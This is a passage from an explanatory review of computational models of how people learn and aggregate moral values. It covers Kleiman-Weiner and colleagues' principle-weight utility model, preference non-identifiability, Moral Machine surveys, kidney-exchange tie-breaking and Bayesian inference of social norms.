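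*Learning social rules* raises a different objection. It may be rational to infer the narrowest rule that fits what one's elders say, but people can also ask what a rule is for and change it if it serves its purpose badly. A child who sees that only men vote can correctly infer that the rule covers only men. But no sensible purpose of voting applies to men and not to women, so the rule is as arbitrary as one that separates people with odd and even birthdays. May similarly objects that the learner's evidence is mainly what parents or society count as a violation, and they could be wrong.

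### Utilities that include other people

Knowing what counts as a violation does not tell a child how much to give up for a brother, a classmate or a stranger. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model how people might learn these trade-offs. They start with an agent *i* who cares only about its own welfare, Rᵢ, and then let the agent care about others:

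Uᵢ = (1 − c) · Rᵢ + c · Σ aᵢⱼ · Rⱼ, summed over everyone else j.

The number *c*, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent puts on other people, and aᵢⱼ is how much it values person *j* in particular.

The utility is recursive because the formula can take its own results as inputs. If Tom's utility includes his sister's utility, and hers includes her son's welfare, then Tom has a reason to help a nephew he has never met. If *c* is 0.4 for both of them, Tom values his sister at 0.5, and she values her son at 0.8, then the nephew's welfare gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.064 through his sister. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe these higher levels of recursion in an appendix but use only the basic formula in their simulations.

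Nobody could learn a separate aᵢⱼ for every person they might meet. The model therefore derives these values from six principles.

| Principle | Whom it covers |
|---|---|
| Self | The agent |
| Kin | Relatives |
| In-group | People who share a group that the culture considers important, such as a nation or religion |
| All people | Everyone else, without exception |
| Direct reciprocity | Particular people who cooperate with the agent, such as friends and neighbours |
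| Indirect reciprocity | Members of a wider cooperative community, such as friends of friends |

Each principle has a weight. To find how much an agent values someone, the model adds up the weights of the principles that cover that person:

aᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σ wₚ · fₚ(i, j), summed over the principles p.

Here wₚ is the weight of principle *p*, and fₚ(i, j) is 1 if the principle covers the pair and 0 otherwise. The term φᵢⱼ is a personal attachment, such as love, that no principle explains. An agent who puts a weight of 0.2 on kin, 0.1 on the in-group and 0.05 on all people values a sister in the same group at 0.35 and a stranger outside it at 0.05. The value of *c* is 1 minus the weight on the self.

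The six weights add up to 1, so someone who puts 0.6 on herself has only 0.4 left for the other principles. Without a personal attachment, she cannot value anyone else at more than 0.4. The utility formula then multiplies this by *c*, which is also 0.4, so a unit of her closest relative's welfare counts for at most 0.16, compared with 0.6 for a unit of her own. In this version of the model, ordinary devotion to family has to come largely from attachments.

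### Inferring values from a gift

People do not always choose what they value most. The model allows for this with a probabilistic choice rule:

P(a) = exp(β · EU(a)) / Σ exp(β · EU(a′)), summed over all available acts a′.

EU is expected utility, and β measures how strongly the agent favors better options. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, the agent becomes almost certain to choose the best option.

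Suppose Ben can keep 4 units of welfare for himself or give his brother 10, and that he puts 0.4 of his weight on other people. Keeping the 4 units is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 to him. An observer who is unsure how much Ben values his brother gives equal priors to two possible weights, 0.8 (part of which must be a personal attachment) and 0.2. If Ben gives, the observer, with β at 1, reasons as follows.

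| Brother's weight | Utility of giving | Probability of giving | Posterior after the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 = 3.2 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

If Ben had kept the 4 units, the probability that he values his brother highly would have fallen to 0.27.

How much the observer learns from the same gift depends on the sharpness, β, that the observer attributes to Ben. If β is 5, the posterior for the higher value rises from 0.80 to more than 0.999, because someone who cared little for his brother would almost never give by mistake. If β is 0.1, the posterior is only 0.53, because Ben would choose almost at random.

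### Learning about individuals and their group together

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates individuals and their group together. It assumes that people's weights vary around a group average, which acts as the group's moral norm. The learner estimates this average from the members she has watched and uses it to help interpret the members she knows less well.

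Suppose the members of a group put an average weight of 0.5 on kin, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a few choices by a new acquaintance from that group suggest a weight of only 0.1. If that estimate has a standard error of 0.2, a Bayesian learner should put the acquaintance's weight at 0.42, close to the group's average. If many more observations still suggested 0.1 but reduced the standard error to 0.05, her estimate should fall to 0.18. The group's average affects her estimate most when she has little other evidence, which helps her judge typical members but can make her unfair to an acquaintance who differs from the group.

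The principles also reduce how much a learner must learn. In a society of 20 people, there are 380 facts about how much one person values another, but only 120 weights on principles. A learner who knows that Ben puts a high weight on kin can also predict how he will treat a cousin who joins the society later.

To test the inference, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 agents in two groups of ten, in which each agent had one relative. The agents chose either whether to accept a loss to give someone else a larger benefit, or which of two other people would receive a benefit. A simulated learner observed 500, 1,000 or 2,000 of these choices, most of them made by her own relative and group. She knew who was related and who belonged to which group, but had to infer which agents had reciprocal relationships.

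The learner soon estimated the weights of her relative and her own group accurately, but remained very uncertain about the other group's weight. She quickly identified the wider cooperative community, but was slower and made more mistakes identifying which pairs of agents had a direct reciprocal relationship, because such pairs were rare.

The simulation was a fairly easy test because the agents chose by the probabilistic rule, with β at 5, and the learner interpreted their choices by the same rule. The two groups were also the same size and had similar values. The result shows that the calculation can recover values from behaviour when its assumptions are true. The simulation used no data from children, so it does not show that children make such inferences.

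### Taking on other people's values

People can work out what others value without adopting those values. For example, a child may understand that a bully cares only about himself without becoming selfish too. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that learners also have preferences about which values to hold, and they model two of these preferences, external and internal alignment.

In external alignment, learners move towards the values of the people they care about. The learner chooses her weights to minimise

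Σ aₗᵢ · Σ (wₗₚ − wᵢₚ)², summed over other people i and principles p,

where aₗᵢ is how much the learner currently values person *i*, wₗₚ is the learner's own weight on principle *p*, and wᵢₚ is the weight she believes person *i* puts on it. The answer is an average of other people's weights in which each person counts in proportion to how much the learner values them.

Suppose a child starts with no principles and an attachment of 1 to her mother, who gives the in-group a weight of 0.3. Five neighbours in the same group give it a weight of only 0.1. At first the child values only her mother, so she adopts the weight of 0.3. That weight makes her value the neighbours too, so their values begin to influence hers. If we ignore the other principles, her weight on the in-group falls to 0.19 at the next step and eventually settles at 0.21. If her attachment to her mother were 10, it would settle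 at 0.28.

In the simulations, learners with a strong attachment to a caregiver adopted the caregiver's values, while those with a weak attachment developed values between the caregiver's and the group's. Attachment to an impartial moral exemplar, such as Martin Luther King Jr., drew learners towards impartial principles. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that a demagogue could narrow people's sympathies in the same way.

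Two experiments in *Moral alchemy* (Magid and Schulz, 2017) provide some human evidence for a related effect. When participants believed that a loved one cared about a behaviour more than they did themselves, they rated it as more morally important, and were more likely to expect third parties to see it as wrong, than when they considered it outside a caring relationship. This fits the idea that values spread through affection, but the findings concern the importance of single behaviours, not the averaging of weights that the model describes.

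### Making values fit one's attachments

External alignment cannot produce a value outside the range that already exists in a society, so the child in the example must end up between 0.1 and 0.3. If nobody gives outsiders any weight, averaging people's values cannot lead a learner to do so.

Internal alignment can, because it adjusts a person's principles to how she feels about particular people. She chooses new weights that minimise

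Σ [aₗᵢ − Σ wₗₚ · fₚ(L, i)]², summed over other people i.

The first term in the brackets is how much she values each person, including any attachment. The inner sum is how much she should value that person under her new principles.

Suppose Nora knows ten people in her own group and ten outsiders. She gives a weight of 0.3 to her own group and 0 to all people. Then she befriends one of the outsiders and values that person at 1. She still values the other nine at 0, so her average for outsiders is now 0.1. The weights that best fit her feelings are 0.1 on all people and 0.2 on her own group. With these weights, she still values members of her own group at 0.3, but she now gives some weight to outsiders she has never spoken to.

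If Nora's attachment stays at 1 and she repeats the adjustment, the weights become 0.2 and 0.1, and then 0.3 and 0. Each repetition counts the same friendship as a new reason to value outsiders. In the simulations, the learners' attachments to their caregivers worked against this drift. Still, repeatedly thinking about one friendship seems too little to eliminate Nora's preference for her own group.

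Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate internal alignment with Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with Jim, a runaway slave, conflicts with the racial values he grew up with. Huck changes because his values do not fit his feelings, not because he copies Jim as a moral exemplar. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this process to reflective equilibrium, but reflective equilibrium would also let Huck reconsider his feelings, which their formula treats as fixed.

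They acknowledge that people resolve such conflicts in other ways, so consistency by itself favours neither a wider nor a narrower morality. A father with homophobic views who learns that his son is gay might give more weight to all people, treat his son as an exception, or love his son less. Negative attachments reduce the weights on principles that cover the hated person, so someone robbed by an outsider may come to care less about outsiders in general.

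### Moral change over simulated generations

In further simulations, each generation of learners observed the one before, inferred its values and set its own. The first generation put most of its weight on kin and the in-group. In each generation, 5, 15 or 25 per cent of the agents formed a new attachment to someone other than their caregiver.

When agents formed attachments at random, about half of the new attachments were to outsiders. At a rate of 5 per cent, the society changed very little. At 15 per cent, it shifted completely to impartial principles, but only after many generations. At 25 per cent, impartial principles dominated after three generations. When agents formed attachments mostly with people they met often, who were usually in their own group, impartial principles took about ten generations to overtake the others even at 25 per cent. Without internal alignment, almost nothing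 changed at any of these rates.

A moral exemplar could change a society in a single generation, and the change was larger when the exemplar influenced 75 per cent of the agents rather than 25 per cent. The change stopped growing once the exemplar was gone, unless later generations were also exposed to the exemplar, as people are through stories and rituals about saints.

A society that started with impartial values did not become more parochial when its members formed attachments within their own groups. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that moral progress may work like a ratchet, because people with impartial principles already value members of their own group, so these attachments create no inconsistency. However, their formula implies that such attachments can add some weight to the in-group. Suppose Nora valued everyone at 0.3, then formed an attachment that added 1 to her valuation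 of one of the ten people in her group. Her average valuation of the group would rise to 0.4, and the best fit would be a weight of 0.3 on all people and 0.1 on the in-group. In the full model, other principles may absorb the difference. The ratchet also depends on positive attachments, since hatred of an outsider can reverse it.

The useful prediction from these simulations is the qualitative one that friendships across groups should widen people's sympathies faster than friendships within them. The simulated speed of change can't be converted into years, and the rates of 5, 15 and 25 per cent are not estimates of how often people form attachments. May gives a historical example that seems to fit. American attitudes towards gay people changed across many age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations, so generational replacement explains little of the change. He thinks a larger factor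 was that people already loved relatives and friends who later came out, and resolved the conflict between that love and their disapproval by accepting gay people in general. This resembles internal alignment more than it resembles children inferring rules from examples. But polls show only that attitudes changed, and other explanations are possible.

### Choices between money and other people's pain

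The utility formula and choice rule are easier to test than the account of moral change. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, review experiments that fit a similar model to real decisions by adults. A participant chooses between two options, one of which brings more money but also more electric shocks. The participant always gets the money, and the shocks go either to the participant or to an anonymous stranger. The model gives the more harmful option a value of

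V = (1 − κ) · Δm − κ · Δs,

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks and κ is the participant's aversion to harm. For 10 extra units of money and 5 extra shocks, the value is 1 if κ is 0.6 and −0.5 if κ is 0.7. The probability of choosing the option then follows a rule like the one that Ben's observer used.

On average, participants needed more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves. Brain scans suggested that they valued money less when they got it by hurting someone else. Participants who showed the pattern more strongly had weaker responses to that money in a region involved in valuing rewards, and their responses to the stranger's pain did not predict the pattern. In the formula of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, the natural reading would instead be that participants gave a stranger's pain more weight than their own.

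A correlation in a brain scan is limited evidence, but it raises a difficulty for any model based only on how much welfare each person ends up with. Two cases can involve the same money and the same shocks for each person, yet differ morally because in one of them one person chose to harm the other. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe an extension that could represent this difference by subtracting a penalty from an agent's utility when the act itself breaks a prohibition, but they did not include it in the simulations.

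### Separating values from errors

Both models infer values from behaviour, which requires an assumption about how values lead to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to determine this assumption. They treat a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function (what the person wants) and a planning algorithm (how the person tries to get it). Many different pairs of reward functions and planning algorithms produce the same behaviour.

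Ben's gift shows how. All three of these descriptions give him a probability of 0.69 of helping his brother:

- Giving is worth 3.2 to Ben and keeping is worth 2.4. He usually chooses the better option (β = 1).
- Giving is worth −3.2 to Ben and keeping is worth −2.4. He usually chooses the worse option (β = −1).
- Ben wants nothing at all. He gives 69 per cent of the time out of habit.

The descriptions all predict this choice, and one can extend each to match everything else Ben will ever do. Observing more of his choices will therefore not change their relative probabilities.

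Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest description, as Occam's razor suggests, does not solve the problem either. The second description differs from the first by only two minus signs, so it is hardly more complicated. Simplicity may even favour a false description, such as one saying that Ben is perfectly rational and wants whatever he happens to do. A true description would have to include his actual biases, which could take a long time to write down.

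Such an ambiguity would matter less in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, observes that if two theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. The same is true for an observer who only wants to predict whether Ben will give. But a friend who wants to help Ben get what he wants should make gifts easier under the first description and harder under the second. The ambiguity also affects a child who is about to adopt Ben's values through external alignment.

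Nobody seriously believes that Ben wants the opposite of everything he pursues, and Armstrong and Mindermann do not recommend believing it. They conclude that an observer needs simple normative assumptions that do not come from observation alone. People presumably share many such assumptions, including that others usually try to get what they want and often succeed. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues build this one into their model by making β positive, which rules out from the start the description of Ben as wanting the opposite of what he pursues.

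Excluding perverse descriptions does not remove smaller errors, which are more troublesome because they are plausible. Suppose Carla values visiting her sick uncle exactly as much as staying at home, so she would visit half the time, but she forgets about the visit on half of all occasions. She then visits only a quarter of the time. An observer who doesn't know that she forgets, and who assumes the probabilistic choice rule with β at 1, will infer that staying at home is worth 1.1 units more to her. More observations would make the observer more confident in this wrong answer. The rule allows only for errors that depend on how close the options are in value, so an observer who uses it will mistake any steady bias for a preference.

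The observer could also ask Carla, or notice that she is upset when she realises she forgot. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that learners could use praise, punishment and explicit statements, such as a declaration that family comes first. Such evidence would probably help a great deal in practice, but the theorem still applies, because speaking and looking upset are also behaviour. The observer has to assume that Carla is sincere and knows her own mind, though this is often safer than assuming that she never forgets.

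### What the six principles leave out

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that their principles cannot represent exchanges based on merit, effort or punishment. Suppose a teacher gives a prize to whichever pupil worked hardest. If several winners are her neighbours' children, the model may infer that she favours her neighbours. If the winners have nothing in common but hard work, it will treat her decisions as noise. The weights also cannot vary with the situation. A parent may rightly favour her own child at home but not while supervising a school trip, and the model must give her one weight on kin in both settings.

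The model also assumes that everything people care about reduces to a single number, welfare, though some people refuse to trade away certain values no matter what they would get in return. It does not include norms like returning one's tray after a meal, a gap that later work on inferring shared norms addresses.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues accept these limits as part of a trade-off. A machine that had to learn separately how much everyone values everyone else would need far more data and could infer nothing about strangers. A machine with a few fixed principles would learn quickly but might miss much of what people care about. They regard their six principles as one compromise between the two and expect others to improve on them. They also suggest that a machine could ask people about ambiguous cases instead of waiting to observe them. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision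 Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies the model to people's judgements about self-driving cars.

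## Moral weights estimated from surveys, 2018 to 2025

Kim and colleagues set out to explain judgements collected by the Moral Machine, a public website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. The car can stay on course and kill one group, or swerve and kill another. The groups are drawn from 20 kinds of character, including a girl, an elderly man, a female doctor, a criminal and a dog. Some dilemmas set passengers against pedestrians, and the pedestrians may be crossing legally, illegally or where there is no signal. Each session has 13 dilemmas. By October 2017 the site had collected over 30 million answers from more than 3 million people.

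The respondents were people who came across the website and chose to play, so they do not represent any country's population. The site's designers varied the characters' age, sex, fitness, social status, species and number, whether they were passengers, whether they were obeying the law, and whether the car had to swerve to save them. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) puts the eventual total at about 40 million decisions from over 200 countries and reports the answers to some of the dilemmas.

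| The car is heading for | It could swerve into | Choice | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man | A boy | Save the boy | 89% |
| A boy crossing illegally | An old man crossing legally | Save the boy | 65% |
| A pregnant woman crossing illegally | A cat crossing legally | Save the woman | 78% |
| An old woman crossing illegally | A cat crossing legally | Save the woman | 67% |

Most respondents chose to spare the young and to save humans over animals, but a third would have let a car run over an old woman to save a cat. They were stating choices without having to act in a split second or live with the result, and some may have been playing for fun.

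### From characters to weights

Kim and colleagues assume that a respondent works out the value of each outcome and tends to choose the better one. Their model does this in four steps:

1. Count the characters that each choice would save, and note circumstances such as crossing on a red light.
2. Convert the characters into 18 abstract features. A female doctor, for example, counts as female and as a doctor.
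3. Multiply each feature by the weight that the respondent gives it, and add up the results for each choice.
4. Subtract the value of staying from the value of swerving to get *U*. The probability of swerving is 1 / (1 + exp(−U)).

Suppose swerving would save a female doctor and staying would save two old men. A respondent gives every person a weight of 0.8, with 0.2 more for a woman, 0.4 more for a doctor and 0.5 less for an old person. Swerving is worth 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.4 and staying is worth 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6. The difference, *U*, is 0.8, so the respondent chooses to swerve with probability 0.69.

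Eight or thirteen answers are too few to determine 18 weights, and a respondent may never see some of the characters. Kim and colleagues therefore use a hierarchical model like the one in the previous section, with each respondent's weights *w* drawn from a normal distribution around the group's average weights *m*:

w ~ Normal(m, Σ).

The matrix Σ describes how much members of the group differ on each weight and how the weights are correlated. Suppose the weights on infants and on pregnant women each have a standard deviation of 0.5, with a correlation of 0.8. If a respondent's answers put her weight on infants 0.5 above average, the model raises its estimate of her weight on pregnant women by 0.4, even if she has never seen a dilemma with a pregnant woman.

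To test the model, Kim and colleagues selected 10,000 respondents at random and drew samples of 4 to 128 people from them. They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models:

| Model | Describes outcomes by | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline 1 | Characters | One set for everyone |
| Baseline 2 | Abstract features | One set for everyone |
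| Baseline 3 | Abstract features | A set for each person, estimated separately |
| Full model | Abstract features | A set for each person, linked through the group |

The full model predicted better than all three baselines, and its accuracy rose as the samples grew. Baseline 3 did not improve with more respondents because it does not use one person's answers to predict another's. The difference in accuracy between Baseline 3 and the full model is the benefit of pooling. But the test treated every sample as a single group, so it does not show that countries or cultures are the right groups to pool.

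### Averaging a million voters

A car needs one decision, however many people it has models of. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18 million Moral Machine answers from 1.3 million people to build a system that makes one. They fitted a separate set of weights β to each voter's answers. The probability that a voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is

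P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z)),

where *x* and *z* are lists of features and Φ converts the difference in value into a probability using the normal curve. They then averaged the 1.3 million sets of weights, and the car chooses the outcome with the highest value on the averaged weights. It can do this in an instant, whereas polling a million models would take far too long.

Different voting rules often produce different winners from the same votes. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the averaged model avoids this problem, because the outcome with the highest value wins or ties under any rule that treats all voters and all outcomes equally and never penalises an outcome for gaining support. But the theorem applies only after the averaging, which can overrule a majority. Suppose two voters favour staying by 1 unit each and a third favours swerving by 3. Their models give staying probabilities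 of 0.84, 0.84 and 0.001, so staying gets 56 per cent of the vote. The average value, however, favours swerving by a third of a unit, so the car swerves.

Such reversals seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model's choice matched the result of a vote among the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten.

This is good evidence that the average can stand in for the individual models, but those models may not represent the voters well, because the data contain only about 14 answers per voter and the model has 23 features. Noothigattu and colleagues ran simulations with 20 features in which they knew the voters' true weights. Models fitted to 30 answers each picked the right winner among five options only 75 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for models fitted to 100 answers each. Noothigattu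 and colleagues suggest making up for the shortage of answers by pooling information across voters, as Kim and colleagues do.

### What a simple model misses

Both models add up weights, so each character contributes the same amount whoever is on the other side. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths looked for patterns that such sums can't capture. They used 15 million decisions about which of two groups of pedestrians an empty car should hit. Their simple model had 22 weights, one for each kind of character plus penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. They also trained a neural network with over 3,000 parameters, which is hard to interpret but can learn almost any pattern. Where the two models' predictions differed most, they looked for a pattern they could name, added it to the simple model and repeated the comparison.

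Agrawal and colleagues compared the simple model with the network because the data can mislead. In the dilemma where the simple model was furthest from the data, 99.4 per cent of 649 respondents let the car kill four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11 to 26 per cent did so, and the network predicted 17 per cent. They attribute the result to noise, but chance could hardly produce so large a gap with that many respondents. A recording fault or a batch of fake answers seems more likely.

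The two models disagreed most when a person was crossing illegally and an animal was crossing legally. The simple model added the penalty for crossing illegally to the penalty for swerving, and together they outweighed the difference in value between the person and the animal. A similar model in the earlier paper by Agrawal and colleagues predicted that only 41 per cent of respondents would save a pregnant woman over a cat, but 78 per cent did.

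| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple model | 75.6% |
| Adding six contrasts, such as people against animals and young against old | 76.0% |
| Adding finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people | 76.4% |
| Adding combinations of two conditions | 76.4% |
| Adding combinations of three conditions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The overall gain of 1.2 percentage points is small, but the average does not show the large errors in some kinds of dilemma. The additions also make the model harder to read, though a person can still inspect every weight.

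The process also revealed patterns that the researchers confirmed in new experiments. When the choice was between a person and a dog, participants saved criminals at rates 11 to 28 per cent lower than other people. They also tended to excuse children for crossing illegally, but less so if an adult was with them. A fixed weight for a child cannot represent this, because the child's effect on the decision depends on who else is crossing.

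### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Kidney exchange, in which patients swap willing but incompatible donors, can produce the ties described earlier. For example, if one patient has blood type B and a type A donor, and two others each have blood type A and a type B donor, only one of the two can swap with the first patient. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used surveys to break such ties.

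They first asked 100 people which attributes a policy for allocating kidneys ought to consider and which it ought not to. Age was the most popular, with 80 in favour and 10 against, though the question had mentioned age as an example. Health-related behaviour and general health came next. A further 289 people then compared every pair of eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Freedman and colleagues gave each type of patient a score *p* such that the probability of choosing patient *i* over patient *j* is

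P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

The young, healthy patient who rarely drank was chosen in 94 per cent of comparisons and scored 1. An otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, so the model predicts that 81 per cent of people would choose the healthy one.

Noothigattu and colleagues object that these scores measure how often people prefer a patient, not the benefit of treating one. Even if nine people in ten would choose the younger patient, saving that patient may not be nine times as valuable. Freedman and colleagues reduce this problem by having the algorithm first find the largest possible number of transplants. It then maximises the total score without reducing that number, so a high-scoring patient can never displace two others. They also tried nearly equal scores, from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, and the results hardly changed.

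In simulations of five years of matching, the algorithm found kidneys for about 62 per cent of patients whether or not it used the scores. But with the scores, it matched the most favoured type of patient nearly twice as often as the least favoured, an old, heavy-drinking patient with a history of cancer. Almost all the change affected hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. For these patients, the tie-break could decide whether they get a kidney. Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They would first want doctors, patients, donors and others to help set them.

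### Whether people give the same answer twice

Researchers usually ask each question once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) instead repeated six kidney allocation dilemmas in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order in which the patients and their features appeared. They ran two studies, with 30 and 82 participants. In the larger one, participants made their usual choice over 99 per cent of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the answer. On controversial dilemmas, they departed from their usual choice about 12 to 14 per cent of the time, and the range across both studies was 10 to 18 per cent. This rate cannot exceed 50 per cent, even for someone choosing at random, because the usual choice is the one a participant makes most often.

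The models predict some inconsistency. In Kim and colleagues' formula, a respondent chooses almost at random when two outcomes are close in value, and they found that people took longer over the dilemmas that their model rated as close. Boerstler and colleagues likewise found that answers were less stable when participants took longer or rated the decision as harder. Random slips of this kind should largely cancel out over enough questions. A more worrying result is that models fitted to different sessions with the same person made significantly different predictions. This suggests that some people were changing how they decided, in which case a single survey would record the method a person used that day.

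Active learning, in which a program chooses each question based on the answers so far, may make surveys of moral preferences more efficient. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that its effectiveness depends on what the program assumes about people's preferences and on how much their answers vary.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public while they compared kidney patients. Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum represents badly. For example, someone may care whether a patient has children but not how many, whereas a model with a single weight per child gives the second child as much weight as the first. Participants also ignored some features to keep hard decisions manageable. Six expressed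 doubt about their judgements, and four changed their minds during the interview.

Twenty interviews cannot show how common these habits are, and explaining a choice to an interviewer may change it. But changing one's mind after reflection is different from making a mistake. If someone first favours the younger patient and later decides that age should not count, averaging the two answers gives age half its original weight, which is a view the person never held.

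### From what people choose to what a machine should do

Even a perfect model of stable opinions would leave the moral question open. Noothigattu and colleagues argue for following the public on practical grounds, because ethicists have debated for centuries without agreeing on principles and a self-driving car still has to do something. They would consult the model only when there is no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it. Another argument for following the public is that fairness requires giving people a say in policies they will have to live with.

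Noothigattu and colleagues also quote an argument that combining many people's views may give morally better decisions than any one person would make, because individual mistakes cancel out. This can happen only under certain conditions. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, but this falls to about 2 per cent if each has a 40 per cent chance. Adding more voters helps cancel errors that differ from person to person, but it makes the majority more likely to repeat errors that people share.

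Prejudice is an error of the second sort. Freedman and colleagues try to keep it out by using only attributes that most people consider acceptable, which excludes race. But the same public both chooses the attributes and compares the patients. Criminal records would have passed this test, since nine respondents said that they should count and four said that they should not, but Freedman and colleagues left them out because so few people had mentioned them. The researchers also admit that subtler biases can remain when an attribute such as race is missing from the data. It is also not always clear what counts as prejudice. The low value that people put on criminals may be contempt or a considered view that lawbreakers deserve less protection, and the survey answers would be the same in either case.

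The dilemmas also distort the estimates. In the Moral Machine, respondents know who will die, but a real car would have to act on probabilities of injuries and could not tell a doctor from a criminal. Respondents must also pick one of two outcomes, so someone who thinks a car should ignore sex still has to save either the man or the woman. The model reflects that view only if the person's choices happen to balance out. Asking directly which attributes should not count, as Freedman and colleagues did, at least lets people reject the comparison.

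In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, the order of the scores mattered, but the size of the gaps between them hardly did. Whenever patients tied, a type that 51 per cent of people favoured would therefore get almost the same priority as one that 94 per cent favoured. A lottery weighted by support would give the other 49 per cent some influence, but it would also give some to any prejudice among them.

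People may not want a machine to follow their opinions automatically. Of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, 13 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight.

The argument for following a survey is stronger when the voters know the problem and are affected by the result. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related system for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. Its voters were a few dozen donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the models of these voters predicted their choices with about 90 per cent accuracy. A food pantry that received less under this system would at least have had representatives among the voters. By contrast, Freedman and colleagues' weights, which could decide a tie against a 70-year-old kidney patient, came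 from the opinions of 289 online workers with an average age of 37.

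## Inferring norms and judging exceptions to rules, 2019 to 2026

A newcomer to a community usually has no survey of its norms and must work them out by watching people. But a single act, such as a diner carrying back a tray, may reflect either a norm or a personal wish.

Suppose a new employee sees a colleague walk past a plate of cakes in the office kitchen. The colleague may not want cake, or the cakes may be for a party and nobody is allowed to touch them yet. Suppose also that people take a cake 60 per cent of the time if there is no rule and 5 per cent of the time if there is one, and that the newcomer initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a rule. Seeing one colleague walk past raises that probability to 21 per cent, and seeing four do so raises it to 78 per cent. A single rule would explain why all four took nothing, whereas without a rule each of them must have happened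 not to want cake.

The newcomer learns faster from people who seem to want what they forgo. If a hungry colleague would take a cake 90 per cent of the time when there is no rule, seeing that one person walk past raises the newcomer's credence that a rule exists from 0.1 to 0.51.

The calculation assumes that the colleagues' wishes are independent. If the cakes are visibly stale, everyone will walk past them even without a rule. Seeing someone get told off for taking a cake would help show that a rule exists.

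### Trays and litter

The experiment in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* used evidence of this kind. In one story, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant that has a tray return station and leaves the tray behind. Casey, who is watching, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street, and Darcy can ask Avery to pick it up.

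The researchers recruited 200 Americans online and divided them into five groups for each story. Four groups estimated the quantities that a Bayesian model needs, such as how likely the norm was to exist and how likely Bailey was to return the tray with and without it. The fifth group, about 50 people, said what they would infer from the characters' actions. The researchers then fed the first four groups' estimates into several models and compared the results with the fifth group's answers.

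| Model | Correlation, tray story | Correlation, litter story |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect both wishes and acts | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms affect acts but not wishes | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect acts only by changing wishes | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Wishes only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Participants became less confident that a norm existed when Bailey left the tray, and more confident again if Casey objected. The first three models all predict this.

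The researchers favour the first model, largely because of participants' direct answers. Participants thought that people would be more likely to want to return their trays if there were a norm, which contradicts the second model, and that a norm would make even a reluctant diner more likely to return the tray, which contradicts the third. Yet the second and third models fitted the tray story best, and a model without norms fitted it as well as the first. The researchers suggest that participants differed too much in how they thought about norms for the averages to separate the models. Correlations across a few averages are also a weak test, since any model that predicts the right direction of change will score well.

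Many participants were also sure of both norms before anyone in the stories had acted, so they had little left to learn. The researchers recommend repeating the experiment with a setting so unfamiliar that participants don't know what to expect.

### Learning norms in a simulated orchard

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, extended the idea to groups of artificial agents. They used a Markov game, in which several agents act step by step in a shared environment and each collects its own rewards. The agents eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Each agent looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian", and some norms apply to only one of these roles.

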